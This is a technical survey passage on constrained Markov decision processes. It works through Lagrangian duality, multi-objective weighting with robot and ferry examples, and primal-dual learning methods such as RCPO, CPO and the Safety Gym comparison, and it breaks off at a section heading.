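A search that changes one multiplier at a time can stall at a kink, even though a convex function has no false minima. Khairy and colleagues suggest in passing that their method extends to several costs with this kind of search. Suppose the search first sets the multiplier on strain, λ_1, to 0.25 while the multiplier on nuisance, λ_2, is zero, which gives a bound of 5.25. Any change to λ_1 alone raises the bound, and changing λ_2 alone cannot lower it, because 6 − 3λ_1 does not involve λ_2. If the search only accepts improvements, it stops there, with a bound more than twice the true optimum.

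A better search uses all the slacks at once. If π is the best policy at λ, then for any other multipliers λ′,

D(λ′) ≥ D(λ) + Σ_i (λ′_i − λ_i)(d_i − V_i(π)).

Whenever the sum is positive, λ′ is worse than λ, so solving one MDP rules out a region of multipliers. At λ = (1, 0), for example, the robot takes the short cut, with slacks of 1 and −4. This rules out every pair with λ_1 > 1 + 4λ_2.

Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022) built an algorithm on cuts of this kind in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*. The number of policy-optimisation steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of costs, and only logarithmically with the accuracy required. In their experiments, it outperformed an earlier accelerated method when there were not too many costs. They recommend it for problems with few constraints, which they consider typical in practice.

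### Altman's dual linear program

If the whole model is known, a linear program can find all the multipliers together. According to *The Linear Program approach in multi-chain Markov Decision Process revisited* (1995), researchers had until then used the Lagrangian only for a single constraint and had only linear programs for several. The paper derives the linear program for several constraints from an unconstrained Lagrangian problem. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) treats the Lagrangian and its linear program for countably many states.

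For a finite discounted problem, the program has one unknown φ(s) per state and one multiplier per cost:

minimise (1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) φ(s) + Σ_i λ_i d_i
subject to φ(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) for every pair (s, a),
and λ_i ≥ 0 for every cost i.

Each inequality requires φ(s) to be at least the weighted reward of action a plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For fixed multipliers, the smallest φ that satisfies them all is the best total weighted reward from each state, which is the quantity dynamic programming computes. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts this total to an amount per step, and adding Σ_i λ_i d_i gives D(λ). The program minimizes D(λ) over the multipliers.

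The robot has one state, so write v for (1 − γ)φ. The program minimises v + λ_1 + λ_2 subject to

v ≥ 0 (wait), v ≥ 6 − 4λ_1 − λ_2 (drive fast) and v ≥ 5 − 5λ_2 (short cut).

The solution is v = 0, λ_1 = 1.25 and λ_2 = 1, for a total of 2.25. With these multipliers, all three actions have a weighted reward of 0, so the multipliers alone do not determine how often the robot should take each action.

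No other multipliers do better. Multiplying the three inequalities by the robot's optimal shares of time, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and adding the results gives v ≥ 2.25 − λ_1 − λ_2, so v + λ_1 + λ_2 is always at least 2.25.

### Strong duality and complementary slackness

The lowest bound equals the best reward in every finite CMDP that has a feasible policy, a property called strong duality. Altman's program is the linear-programming dual of the occupancy-measure program from the previous section, so the two have the same optimal value whenever the original is feasible and its optimum is finite. The optimum is always finite here because the shares of time sum to 1. Chen and colleagues, who cite Altman's 1999 textbook for the result, add that with countably many states, a lower bound on all the costs is one sufficient condition for strong duality.

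They also explain it through mixture policies. The Lagrangian is linear in the mixture probabilities and in the multipliers, so a minimax theorem allows maximising over policies and minimising over multipliers to be done in either order. With the policy fixed first, minimising over the multipliers enforces the limits, because raising the multiplier on a violated limit lowers the Lagrangian without bound. Fixing the multipliers first gives the dual problem.

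Strong duality depends on allowing randomised policies. If the robot has to follow one deterministic policy, it can only wait, for a reward of 0. The dual value is still 2.25, because an unconstrained MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so D(λ) does not change. This leaves a duality gap of 2.25, which no choice of multipliers can close.

Strong duality also determines which limits can have a positive price. Let π\* be an optimal policy and λ\* a set of optimal multipliers. Then

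V_r(π\*) = D(λ\*) ≥ L(π\*, λ\*) = V_r(π\*) + Σ_i λ\*_i (d_i − V_i(π\*)) ≥ V_r(π\*).

The two ends are equal, so everything in between is equal too. The optimal policy therefore maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, and λ\*_i (d_i − V_i(π\*)) = 0 for every cost. This last condition, called complementary slackness, means that a multiplier can be positive only if the policy meets the corresponding limit exactly.

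Conversely, a policy is optimal if it is feasible, maximises the Lagrangian at some nonnegative multipliers and satisfies complementary slackness. The proof uses the same argument that Beutler and Ross used for one cost. Chen and colleagues stress that maximising the Lagrangian at λ\* is not enough by itself. For example, the robot that always drives fast maximises the Lagrangian at (1.25, 1) but incurs four times the permitted strain.

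### Multipliers as shadow prices

The optimal multiplier on a cost is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as that cost's threshold loosens. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the term for CMDPs. If the strain threshold rises from 1 to 1.1, the robot can drive fast for 27.5 per cent of the time instead of 25. The extra fast driving adds 0.15 to the reward. It also adds nuisance, so the robot must take the short cut slightly less often, which loses 0.025. The net gain is 0.125, which is the strain multiplier of 1.25 times the 0.1 change in the threshold. Loosening the nuisance threshold by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward, because the nuisance multiplier is 1.

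These rates hold only within a range. The table keeps the strain threshold at 1 and varies the nuisance threshold, d_2.

| Nuisance threshold | Price of strain | Price of nuisance | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0 | 6 | 6 d_2 |
| Between 0.25 and 4 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 + d_2 |
| Above 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.25 |

When the nuisance limit is very tight, the robot can drive fast so rarely that strain stays below its limit, and the multiplier on strain is zero. When the nuisance limit is very loose, only the strain limit binds. In between, both limits bind, and the multiplier on strain is five times as high as it is with a loose nuisance limit. A multiplier therefore depends on all the thresholds and does not measure how important a cost is in itself. Changing one threshold can raise or lower the multiplier on another cost.

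The Lagrange multipliers also depend on the rest of the model. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) studied how the optimal value and policy respond to small changes in the transition probabilities, the cost functions and the discount factor γ. They gave conditions under which the optimal value is continuous in γ, and obtained the solution for long-run averages as the limit of discounted solutions as γ approaches 1.

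### How large the multipliers can be

Slater's condition gives an upper limit on the multipliers. Suppose a policy π̄ stays below every threshold by at least ξ > 0. By strong duality,

V_r(π\*) = D(λ\*) ≥ L(π̄, λ\*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + ξ Σ_i λ\*_i,

and therefore

Σ_i λ\*_i ≤ (V_r(π\*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The numerator is the reward lost by following the cautious policy instead of the optimal one. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) uses this form for bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, like the robot's. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1, which gives the simpler bound 1/ξ in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024).

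For the robot, waiting has a reward of 0 and a slack of 1 on both costs, so the sum of the multipliers is at most 2.25. The actual sum, 1.25 + 1, equals this bound. Both inequalities in the derivation hold with equality here because waiting is one of the tied actions and has the same slack on both costs. A different cautious policy can give a weaker bound. For example, driving fast at one step in ten has a reward of 0.6 and a smallest slack of 0.6, which gives a bound of 2.75.

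V_r(π\*) is unknown until the problem is solved, but Chen and colleagues point out that any bound on the optimal value can replace it. The robot can earn at most 6 per step, so its multipliers sum to at most 6. Learning algorithms use such a limit to keep their multipliers within a bounded region. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes Slater's condition as mild in practice, since people usually know a policy that easily meets the constraint.

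A finite CMDP without any slack still has finite optimal multipliers, unlike the machine with a continuous range of speeds, but they may be arbitrarily large. For example, if both of the robot's thresholds are 0, waiting is the only feasible policy and the best reward is 0. The multipliers 1.25 and 1 give a bound of 0, and so does every larger pair.

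## 1980s to 2013: weighted sums and trade-offs among several objectives

A CMDP maximises one quantity and limits the rest. Researchers in multi-objective decision-making start from the same rewards and costs but do not decide in advance which to limit. Instead, they treat all of them as a vector of objectives and look for the combinations of values worth choosing between. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work, which usually combines the objectives in a weighted sum. The Lagrangian is also a weighted sum, so results about which policies can be selected by weights also apply to multipliers.

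### Four speeds for a ferry

Suppose a ferry has one state and four speeds. At each step, its reward is the fares it collects and its cost is the fuel it burns.

| Speed | Fares | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Moored | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 3 | 2 |
| Cruising | 8 | 4 |
| Full | 11 | 10 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the values of all such policies form the Pareto front. If the ferry must keep to one speed, all four speeds are Pareto optimal, because each faster speed earns more but burns more fuel. Running at full speed with the deck heaters on, for fares of 11 and fuel of 12, is not Pareto optimal, because switching the heaters off saves fuel without losing fares. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) calls a policy weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy beats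 it on every objective at once, and running at full speed with the heaters on meets only this weaker condition.

Linear scalarisation replaces the vector of objectives with one weighted sum. With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights matters, so the sum can take the form V_r − λV_1, which is the Lagrangian without its constant term.

The weighted sums are 0 for staying moored, 3 − 2λ for going slowly, 8 − 4λ for cruising and 11 − 10λ for full speed. Full speed is best when λ is below 0.5, cruising is best between 0.5 and 2, and staying moored is best above 2. Going slowly is never best, because it beats staying moored only if λ is below 1.5 and beats cruising only if λ is above 2.5.

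On a graph of fares against fuel use, the slow speed lies below the straight line from "moored" to "cruising". At a fuel use of 2, the line gives fares of 4, but the slow ferry collects only 3. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position. Two sites yield one mineral each, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves more clients, yet no prices for the two minerals would make it the best choice.

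Nonlinear functions can select policies in dents in the Pareto front. One example is the Tchebycheff function, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. According to Roijers and colleagues, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best under some choice of this function's weights. However, a nonlinear function of the totals is not a sum of per-step amounts, so standard dynamic programming does not apply.

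### Randomising fills the dents

If the ferry cruises on a randomly chosen half of its steps and stays moored on the rest, it burns 2 units of fuel and collects 4 in fares. This policy dominates going slowly, so going slowly is no longer on the front once randomisation is allowed.

White showed in 1982 that a deterministic policy that changes over time can also dominate a deterministic stationary policy that no other policy of that kind dominates. With γ = 0.9, a ferry that starts moored and then alternates between cruising and staying moored burns about 1.89 and collects about 3.79, which beats going slowly.

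In every finite MDP, randomisation removes the dents from the set of achievable value vectors. The occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents, and every objective is linear in the occupancy measure, so the achievable value vectors also form a convex polytope. Each of its corners is the value vector of some deterministic policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves this for discounted totals, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves it for long-run averages. Some deterministic policies have value vectors that are not corners, such as the slow ferry, whose value vector lies in the interior.

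In such a region, every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum. The points that beat a Pareto-optimal point v on every objective form a convex set that contains no achievable points. A flat surface through v therefore separates this set from the achievable points. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the weights, none of which is negative. Because the achievable region has finitely many flat sides, the weights can always be chosen to be strictly positive.

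The result took a long time to reach researchers in reinforcement learning. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that for more than a decade people had believed that stationary policies produce irregularly shaped sets of values, and had blamed linear scalarisation for missing parts of the front. They prove that the sets are convex, and point out that this follows from the fact that the set of occupancy measures is convex, which the literature on constrained problems had established by 1983.

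### Finding the policies that are best for some weights

A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. For the ferry, it consists of staying moored, cruising and going at full speed. A finite number of deterministic stationary policies is always enough to form such a set, because the problem is an ordinary MDP once the weights are fixed.

If mixture policies are allowed, mixing suitable members of this set also produces every point on the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a separate search for the Pareto front is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the user's preferences may be nonlinear. Some mixtures are worse than a single policy. For example, a ferry that runs at full speed half the time and stays moored otherwise burns 5 and collects 5.5, which is worse than always cruising.

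White and Kim (1980) imagined that only one of the objectives is real and that the decision-maker does not know which. The probabilities assigned to the objectives then act as weights, so methods for planning under uncertainty about the state can find the best policy for every set of weights. This approach ignores much of the problem's structure, since the decision-maker never learns anything about which objective is real. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) extends dynamic programming directly. For each action in each state, it stores the value vectors that are best for some set of weights, instead of a single number.

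Optimistic linear support instead solves a series of ordinary MDPs, each time choosing the weights at which a new policy could most improve the current set of policies. For the ferry, it might start with λ = 0, where the best policy is full speed, and a very large λ, where it is staying moored. The weighted sums of these two policies cross at λ = 1.1, and solving the MDP there yields the cruising policy. The weighted sum for cruising crosses the other two at λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, where no policy does better than those already found, so the search is complete. Checking the crossings is enough because the best weighted sum is convex and piecewise linear in the weights, as *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

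With two objectives, straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the front. With three or more, completing it also requires knowing which corners share a face, and Li and colleagues object that optimistic linear support does not provide this. Their method solves one MDP to find a first corner, then moves along the front from corner to corner. At each corner, it evaluates the deterministic policies that differ from the current one in a single state, builds the faces that meet there, and keeps those that are optimal for some strictly positive weights. This works because, for almost all rewards and transition probabilities, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. With 20 states and three actions each, a deterministic policy has only 40 such neighbours to evaluate, although the front may still have a great many corners to visit.

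A user with nonlinear preferences may want a point in the middle of a face. Luo and Pappas prove that if the user always prefers an improvement in any objective, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal, where K is the number of objectives. With one reward and m costs, K is m + 1, the same bound Feinberg and Shwartz proved for constrained problems.

### Setting weights, choosing from the front or setting limits

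Fixing the weights in advance requires the least computation, but the designer must know how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. Market prices can sometimes serve as the weights, as when a mine produces several minerals with known prices. If those prices change daily, the operator can compute a coverage set once and pick a policy from it each morning.

When there is no market, weights are hard to choose, partly because they depend on units. If the ferry's fuel is measured in kilograms instead of tonnes, λ must be divided by a thousand. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

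Alternatively, the designer can compute the front and let someone choose from it. Roijers and colleagues recommend this when preferences are vague or when a committee has to agree. They give the example of a new train line that would spoil a view. Few people could put a number on the lost beauty, but more might be able to choose between finished plans. The designer needs to know only which objectives matter. This approach takes more computation, and a front in five or six dimensions is hard to visualize.

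Setting thresholds on all objectives but one requires knowing what level of each cost is acceptable and achievable, since limits that are too tight leave no feasible policy. In return, the solution respects the limits. Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, point out that earlier weighted-sum and Pareto methods do not guarantee required levels for several objectives at once. They treat the reward as one more constraint. Their method looks for a policy whose reward is at least δ and which meets all the other limits, then adjusts δ by bisection. The highest feasible δ is the optimum of the CMDP.

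A limit on a cost does not indicate how much a little more or less of that cost would be worth. Under a fuel limit of 7, the best policy cruises half the time and runs at full speed otherwise, for fares of 9.5. An operator who saw the whole front would notice that cruising all the time collects 8 with a fuel use of only 4, and might well prefer it. The multiplier of 0.5 contains the same information, but the operator has to look at it.

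### When a limit and a weight agree

If a policy is optimal for the weighted sum with some nonnegative weights λ_i, it also solves the constrained problem in which each threshold equals the policy's own cost. The proof is the same as the one Beutler and Ross gave for a single cost. The result holds whether or not randomisation is allowed.

The reverse step, from a constrained problem to a weighted sum, requires randomised policies. By strong duality, every feasible finite CMDP then has multipliers for which its optimal policy maximises the weighted sum. If only deterministic policies are allowed, a fuel limit of 3 makes "slow" the best speed, but no weight selects it.

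Setting thresholds can therefore yield policies that no choice of weights can. Any Pareto-optimal policy, even one in a dent in the Pareto front, solves the constrained problem whose thresholds equal that policy's costs, because a better feasible policy would dominate it. But a solution to a constrained problem may be only weakly Pareto optimal. For example, under a fuel limit of 15, full speed is optimal whether the heaters are on or off.

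| Fuel limit | Matching λ | Best fares, randomised | Best fares at one fixed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 (moored) |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 (slow) |
| 4 | 0.5 to 2 | 8 | 8 (cruising) |
| 7 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 8 (cruising) |
| 12 | 0 | 11 | 11 (full) |

Even with randomisation, limits and weights do not correspond one to one. A limit of 4 corresponds to a range of weights. Limits of 1 and 3 both correspond to λ = 2, where staying moored and cruising tie, but each limit needs a different mix of the two, which the weight does not determine.

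Weights have an advantage when the starting state is uncertain. For fixed weights, some policy is best from every starting state, so an operator who solves the problem again partway through has no reason to switch policies. Lu and colleagues prove a related result for processes that keep returning to every state under any policy: a policy that is Pareto optimal from one starting state is Pareto optimal from all of them. With thresholds, the best policy can depend on the starting state, as in Szepesvári's two-state example.

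### Ranking the objectives

A designer who knows only the objectives' order of importance can use a lexicographic policy, which maximises the first objective, then the second among the policies that tie for best on the first, and so on down the list. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) recommend this for safety because the designer need not know in advance how safe a policy can be.

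Strict rankings can produce extreme policies. If saving fuel comes first, the ferry never leaves the dock, whereas if fares come first, it always runs at full speed and saves fuel only by switching off the heaters. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) gives each ranking some slack, the amount of a higher objective that the policy may give up to improve a lower one. With a slack of 4 on fuel, the ferry can cruise. Slack is measured from the best achievable value, so if a moored ferry burned 1 unit, the same slack would allow 5. The paper represents the objectives as a graph, in which a lexicographic problem is a chain and a CMDP is a fan.

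An early learning method by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) combined rankings with thresholds by treating all values beyond a threshold as equally good. Issabekov and Vamplew found in 2012 that it can fail to find a suitable policy if a constrained objective gives rewards before the end of an episode. Skalse and colleagues prove that their own value-based methods converge under standard conditions if the tolerance for ties is small enough. Another version of their method adjusts the policy by gradient steps and uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each higher-ranked objective close to the level already reached. It therefore follows a weighted sum whose coefficients change during training.

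### Are constraints just moving weights?

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constrained methods in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They discuss C-MORL, which first trains several policies with fixed weights and then finds more policies on the Pareto front by maximising one objective subject to limits on the others. They argue that in practice a Lagrangian enforces these limits, and that the result is "algebraically identical to linear scalarization with dynamically tuned weights".

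For a single policy update, the Lagrangian method makes the same change as a weighted-sum method with the same weights. The thresholds enter the Lagrangian only through the constant Σ_i λ_i d_i, which does not affect the direction in which the policy improves. Like a weighted sum, the Lagrangian also cannot select policies that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve. If the ferry must keep to one speed, no sequence of multipliers makes "slow" the best response.

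This claim holds for how Lagrangian methods update a policy, but a threshold specifies something that a weight does not. The thresholds determine how the weights move, which affects the final policy. Fuel limits of 1 and 3 both lead to λ = 2, but their optimal policies collect 2 and 6 in fares, so no fixed weight distinguishes them. A constrained problem can also be solved without Lagrangian updates. The linear program over occupancy measures returns the correct mixture without any weights chosen in advance. With only four fixed speeds, one could check each against the limit and find "slow".

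### One policy for every set of weights

Training a new policy for each set of weights takes a lot of computation. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input along with the state, so one neural network can serve many users. Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli had already included the weights as an input in 2011, in a method that learned from a fixed dataset.

Such a network has to learn a function that jumps; for example, the ferry's best policy switches directly from cruising to staying moored as λ passes 2. Lu and colleagues observe that almost all weights lead to a corner of the front, although most Pareto-optimal values require randomised policies. They add an entropy bonus, which gives each set of weights a single best value that changes smoothly with the weights. If the ferry's bonus is 0.5 times the entropy (with natural logarithms), fuel use is about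 2.0 at λ = 2 and about 3.0 at λ = 1.85. Fares at λ = 1.85 are 5.98, slightly below the 6 possible without the bonus.

Their algorithm, CAPQL, scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods on four simulated robots and varied less between training runs. They tested it only on weights fairly close to equal, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ends of the front. A larger bonus made training more stable, but too large a bonus lowered the final score.

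A single network can also learn to behave the same way whatever objective weights it is given. Ambadkar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the network towards different behaviour for different weights. They also combine the objectives later in each update, because conflicting gradients can cancel out. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, the resulting front dominated about twice as much of the space of possible values as the best earlier method's front. Without the extra term, the front collapsed to a single point. They attribute the gains to better optimisation, since their method still uses linear scalarisation and cannot reach policies in dents in the front.

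A preference-conditioned policy takes weights as input, not limits, so an operator who needs fuel use to stay below 3 has to try different weights and measure the fuel use for each. The entropy bonus makes this search practical for the ferry, because a small change in λ changes fuel use only slightly. With several limits, the operator has to search over several weights at once.

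## 2005 to 2020: learning the policy and the multipliers together

Altman's dual linear program finds the best multipliers, but it needs every transition probability in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't know these probabilities and can only act and record the rewards and costs that follow. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) turned the Lagrangian into an algorithm that learns from this experience, for problems with long-run average costs.

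An actor-critic algorithm learns both a policy with parameters θ, called the actor, and an estimate of the expected future total from each state, called the critic. Borkar's version kept a separate table entry for every state. Bhatnagar's *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (2010) replaced the tables with functions that have fewer parameters, for discounted problems with several constraints. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan did the same for long-run averages in 2012 and tried the method on a routing problem.

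Borkar's analysis uses the envelope theorem from mathematical economics, which explains why the slope of the dual function D(λ) equals the best policy's slack. A small change in a multiplier may change the best policy, but that change in policy has no first-order effect on D(λ). An algorithm can therefore adjust the multipliers from measured costs without working out how the policy will respond.

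### One round of learning

The algorithm starts with some policy and some multipliers, often zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Use the record to update the critic and to estimate the expected total V_i of each cost.
3. Change θ slightly in the direction that raises V_r − Σ_i λ_i V_i.
4. Replace each multiplier λ_i by max(0, λ_i + η(V_i − d_i)), where η is a small positive step size.

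Each multiplier rises when its cost is above the threshold and falls when the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. Step 3 changes the policy to increase the Lagrangian, and step 4 changes the multipliers to decrease it, so this is a primal-dual method.

The critic's errors drive step 3. Suppose the policy takes action a in state s and the process moves to s′. If v is the critic's estimate of the weighted total, its error is

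δ = r(s, a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s, a) + γ v(s′) − v(s).

A positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm raises v(s) and makes action a more likely in state s. A negative δ has the opposite effects. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) gives the version for long-run averages, which subtracts a running average of the weighted reward instead of discounting. This version also keeps a running average of each cost for step 4 and caps every multiplier at a large constant.

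For example, suppose the delivery robot drives fast at 40 per cent of time steps, takes the short cut at 10 per cent and waits at the rest. Its strain is 1.6 and its nuisance is 0.9, and each has a threshold of 1. If both multipliers are 1, driving fast has a weighted reward of 1 and the other two actions have 0. Step 3 therefore makes the robot drive fast more often, although strain is already over its threshold. With η = 0.1, step 4 raises the strain multiplier to 1.06 and lowers the nuisance multiplier to 0.99. Driving fast still has a weighted reward of 0.77, so strain will keep rising for several more rounds.

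### Three speeds of updating

The critic's correct values depend on the policy and the multipliers, and the best policy depends on the multipliers. Convergence proofs therefore use a different step size for each of the three, with the largest for the critic and the smallest for the multipliers. The policy is then almost constant while the critic adjusts to it, and the multipliers are almost constant while the policy improves.

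In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) state the conditions on the step sizes for the policy and the multiplier. Each sequence of steps must have an infinite sum, so that learning doesn't stall early, and the squares of the steps must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's step must also shrink to zero. Steps of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier, where k is the update number, meet these conditions. After a million updates, the multiplier's step is about 250 times smaller than the policy's.

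Updating the multipliers at a third, slower speed does not worsen the known rate of convergence. Panda and Bhatnagar prove that about ε^(−2.5) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below ε, the same rate an earlier analysis found for an actor-critic without constraints. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes about 316 times as many samples. The resulting policy may still be poor, because the gradient can vanish at a poor policy too. Szepesvári objects to slow multipliers because the best response to nearly fixed multipliers may itself break a limit.

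### A critic trained on the penalised reward

Tessler and colleagues applied this scheme to neural networks in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). Its basic form updates the policy faster than the multiplier. The full algorithm adds a critic, which is trained on the penalised reward r − λc and learns faster than both.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) is designed to handle constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on average torque or on the probability of a crash. A critic cannot learn these directly because it relies on splitting a total into the present step and a discounted future. RCPO therefore trains the policy and critic with a discounted penalty as a guide, but updates the multiplier from the original constraint, measured over whole episodes.

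Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the original constraint. A robot that can reduce its torque to zero from any starting policy meets this condition. The theorem does not guarantee the highest reward. If the condition fails, the penalty may still discourage the cost, but the final policy may violate the limit.

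"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" first tested its method, RCPO, on a grid where shorter paths took a rover past more rocks. RCPO learned faster and with less variation than a primal-dual method without a critic. The paper then trained six simulated robots to move with average torque below 25 per cent, and compared a learned multiplier with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. A weight of 0.1 left the swimming robot above the limit, at 32.8 per cent torque. The same weight cut the torque of HalfCheetah, a running robot, to 13.9 per cent, but its reward fell just below zero.

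With a learned multiplier, the swimmer used 24 per cent torque and earned a reward of 72.7. With the only fixed weight that kept it within the limit, it earned 11.7. HalfCheetah earned 1,547, but its torque of 26.7 per cent was slightly too high. Three robots finished below the limit, and three exceeded it by less than two percentage points. RCPO clearly failed on the two-legged Walker, which earned 592 at 25.2 per cent torque, compared with 3,364 at 24.6 per cent without any penalty.

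The experiments also departed from the theory. In the robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues gave the multiplier a very small step size, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and barely reduced it during training. Most later deep-learning implementations also use constant or nearly constant step sizes, so the convergence theorem applies to an idealised version of them.

### A constrained step near the current policy

A primal-dual method allows violations during training, because the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded its limit. These violations may be harmless in a simulator but not on a factory floor. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method meant to keep every policy during training within the limits, at least approximately. CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update instead of learning multipliers from one update to the next.

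The difficulty is to predict a new policy's cost before running it. CPO uses the advantage A_i(s, a), which is the additional discounted cost expected from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. Here A_i is a plain discounted sum, while V_i and d_i still include the factor 1 − γ. If π_k is the current policy, CPO chooses π to

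maximise E[A_r(s, a)]
subject to V_i(π_k) + E[A_i(s, a)] ≤ d_i for every cost i,
and average divergence between π and π_k ≤ Δ.

The states in these expectations come from running π_k, and the actions come from π. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The upper limit on it defines a "trust region" around the current policy.

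For the delivery robot, the predicted cost would be exact, because every policy spends all its time in the same state. In larger problems, a new policy visits different states, which the prediction ignores. The trust region keeps the resulting error small. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's cost satisfies

V_i(π_{k+1}) ≤ d_i + √(2Δ) γ ε_i / (1 − γ),

where ε_i is the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy, for cost i, in any state. This is a loose guarantee when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 14 ε_i.

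Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a neural network because it has too many parameters, so CPO approximates the reward and costs by linear functions of the parameters, and the divergence by a quadratic function. The dual of this simpler problem has one multiplier for each cost and one for the trust region, so three costs give four unknowns, regardless of the network's size. CPO recomputes these multipliers at every update, then shortens the step if the sampled estimates still violate a constraint. If no step in the trust region can meet the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues describe this recovery step only for a single cost.

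In the experiments with constrained policy optimization (CPO), simulated robots ran in a circle without leaving a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held costs close to the limit. A primal-dual method with the same kind of policy updates usually met the limit by the end of training, but often overcorrected or undercorrected along the way. A four-legged robot trained with this method stayed near the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations by a simpler robot but substantially reduced its reward. Fixed penalties did no better on the four-legged robot, which incurred enormous costs at a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

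### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, a larger comparison reached the opposite conclusion. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the design and first results of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for testing constrained learning. Achiam was also the first author on the CPO paper.

Each of the three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") can be given one of three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box. Each pairing of robot and task has two constrained difficulty levels, making 18 environments. The hazards in the arena change position at random every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues limited the expected cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode.

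They tested five methods. Two were standard methods without constraints, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which both limit how far one update can change the policy. Adding a learned multiplier to each gave TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, and the fifth method was CPO. They trained each method three times per environment, for 10 million steps with the point and car and 100 million with Doggo. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO.

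| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed at least about 97 per cent of the excess cost. CPO removed only about 40 per cent, so its higher return came largely from policies that broke the limit. Ray and colleagues blame the approximations in CPO's update and suspect that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that had helped CPO in 2017, though CPO had nearly met its limits on the earlier tasks without it.

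The Lagrangian methods did not solve safe learning either. On the Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero to the nearest tenth of a per cent, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and caution that better settings might exist.

Their environments report a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but the comparison combines all hazards into one constraint. Earlier experiments by Achiam and colleagues and by Tessler and colleagues also used only one constraint each. These results therefore show how well a single learned multiplier works, but not how several behave when they are updated together.

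### Why costs overshoot

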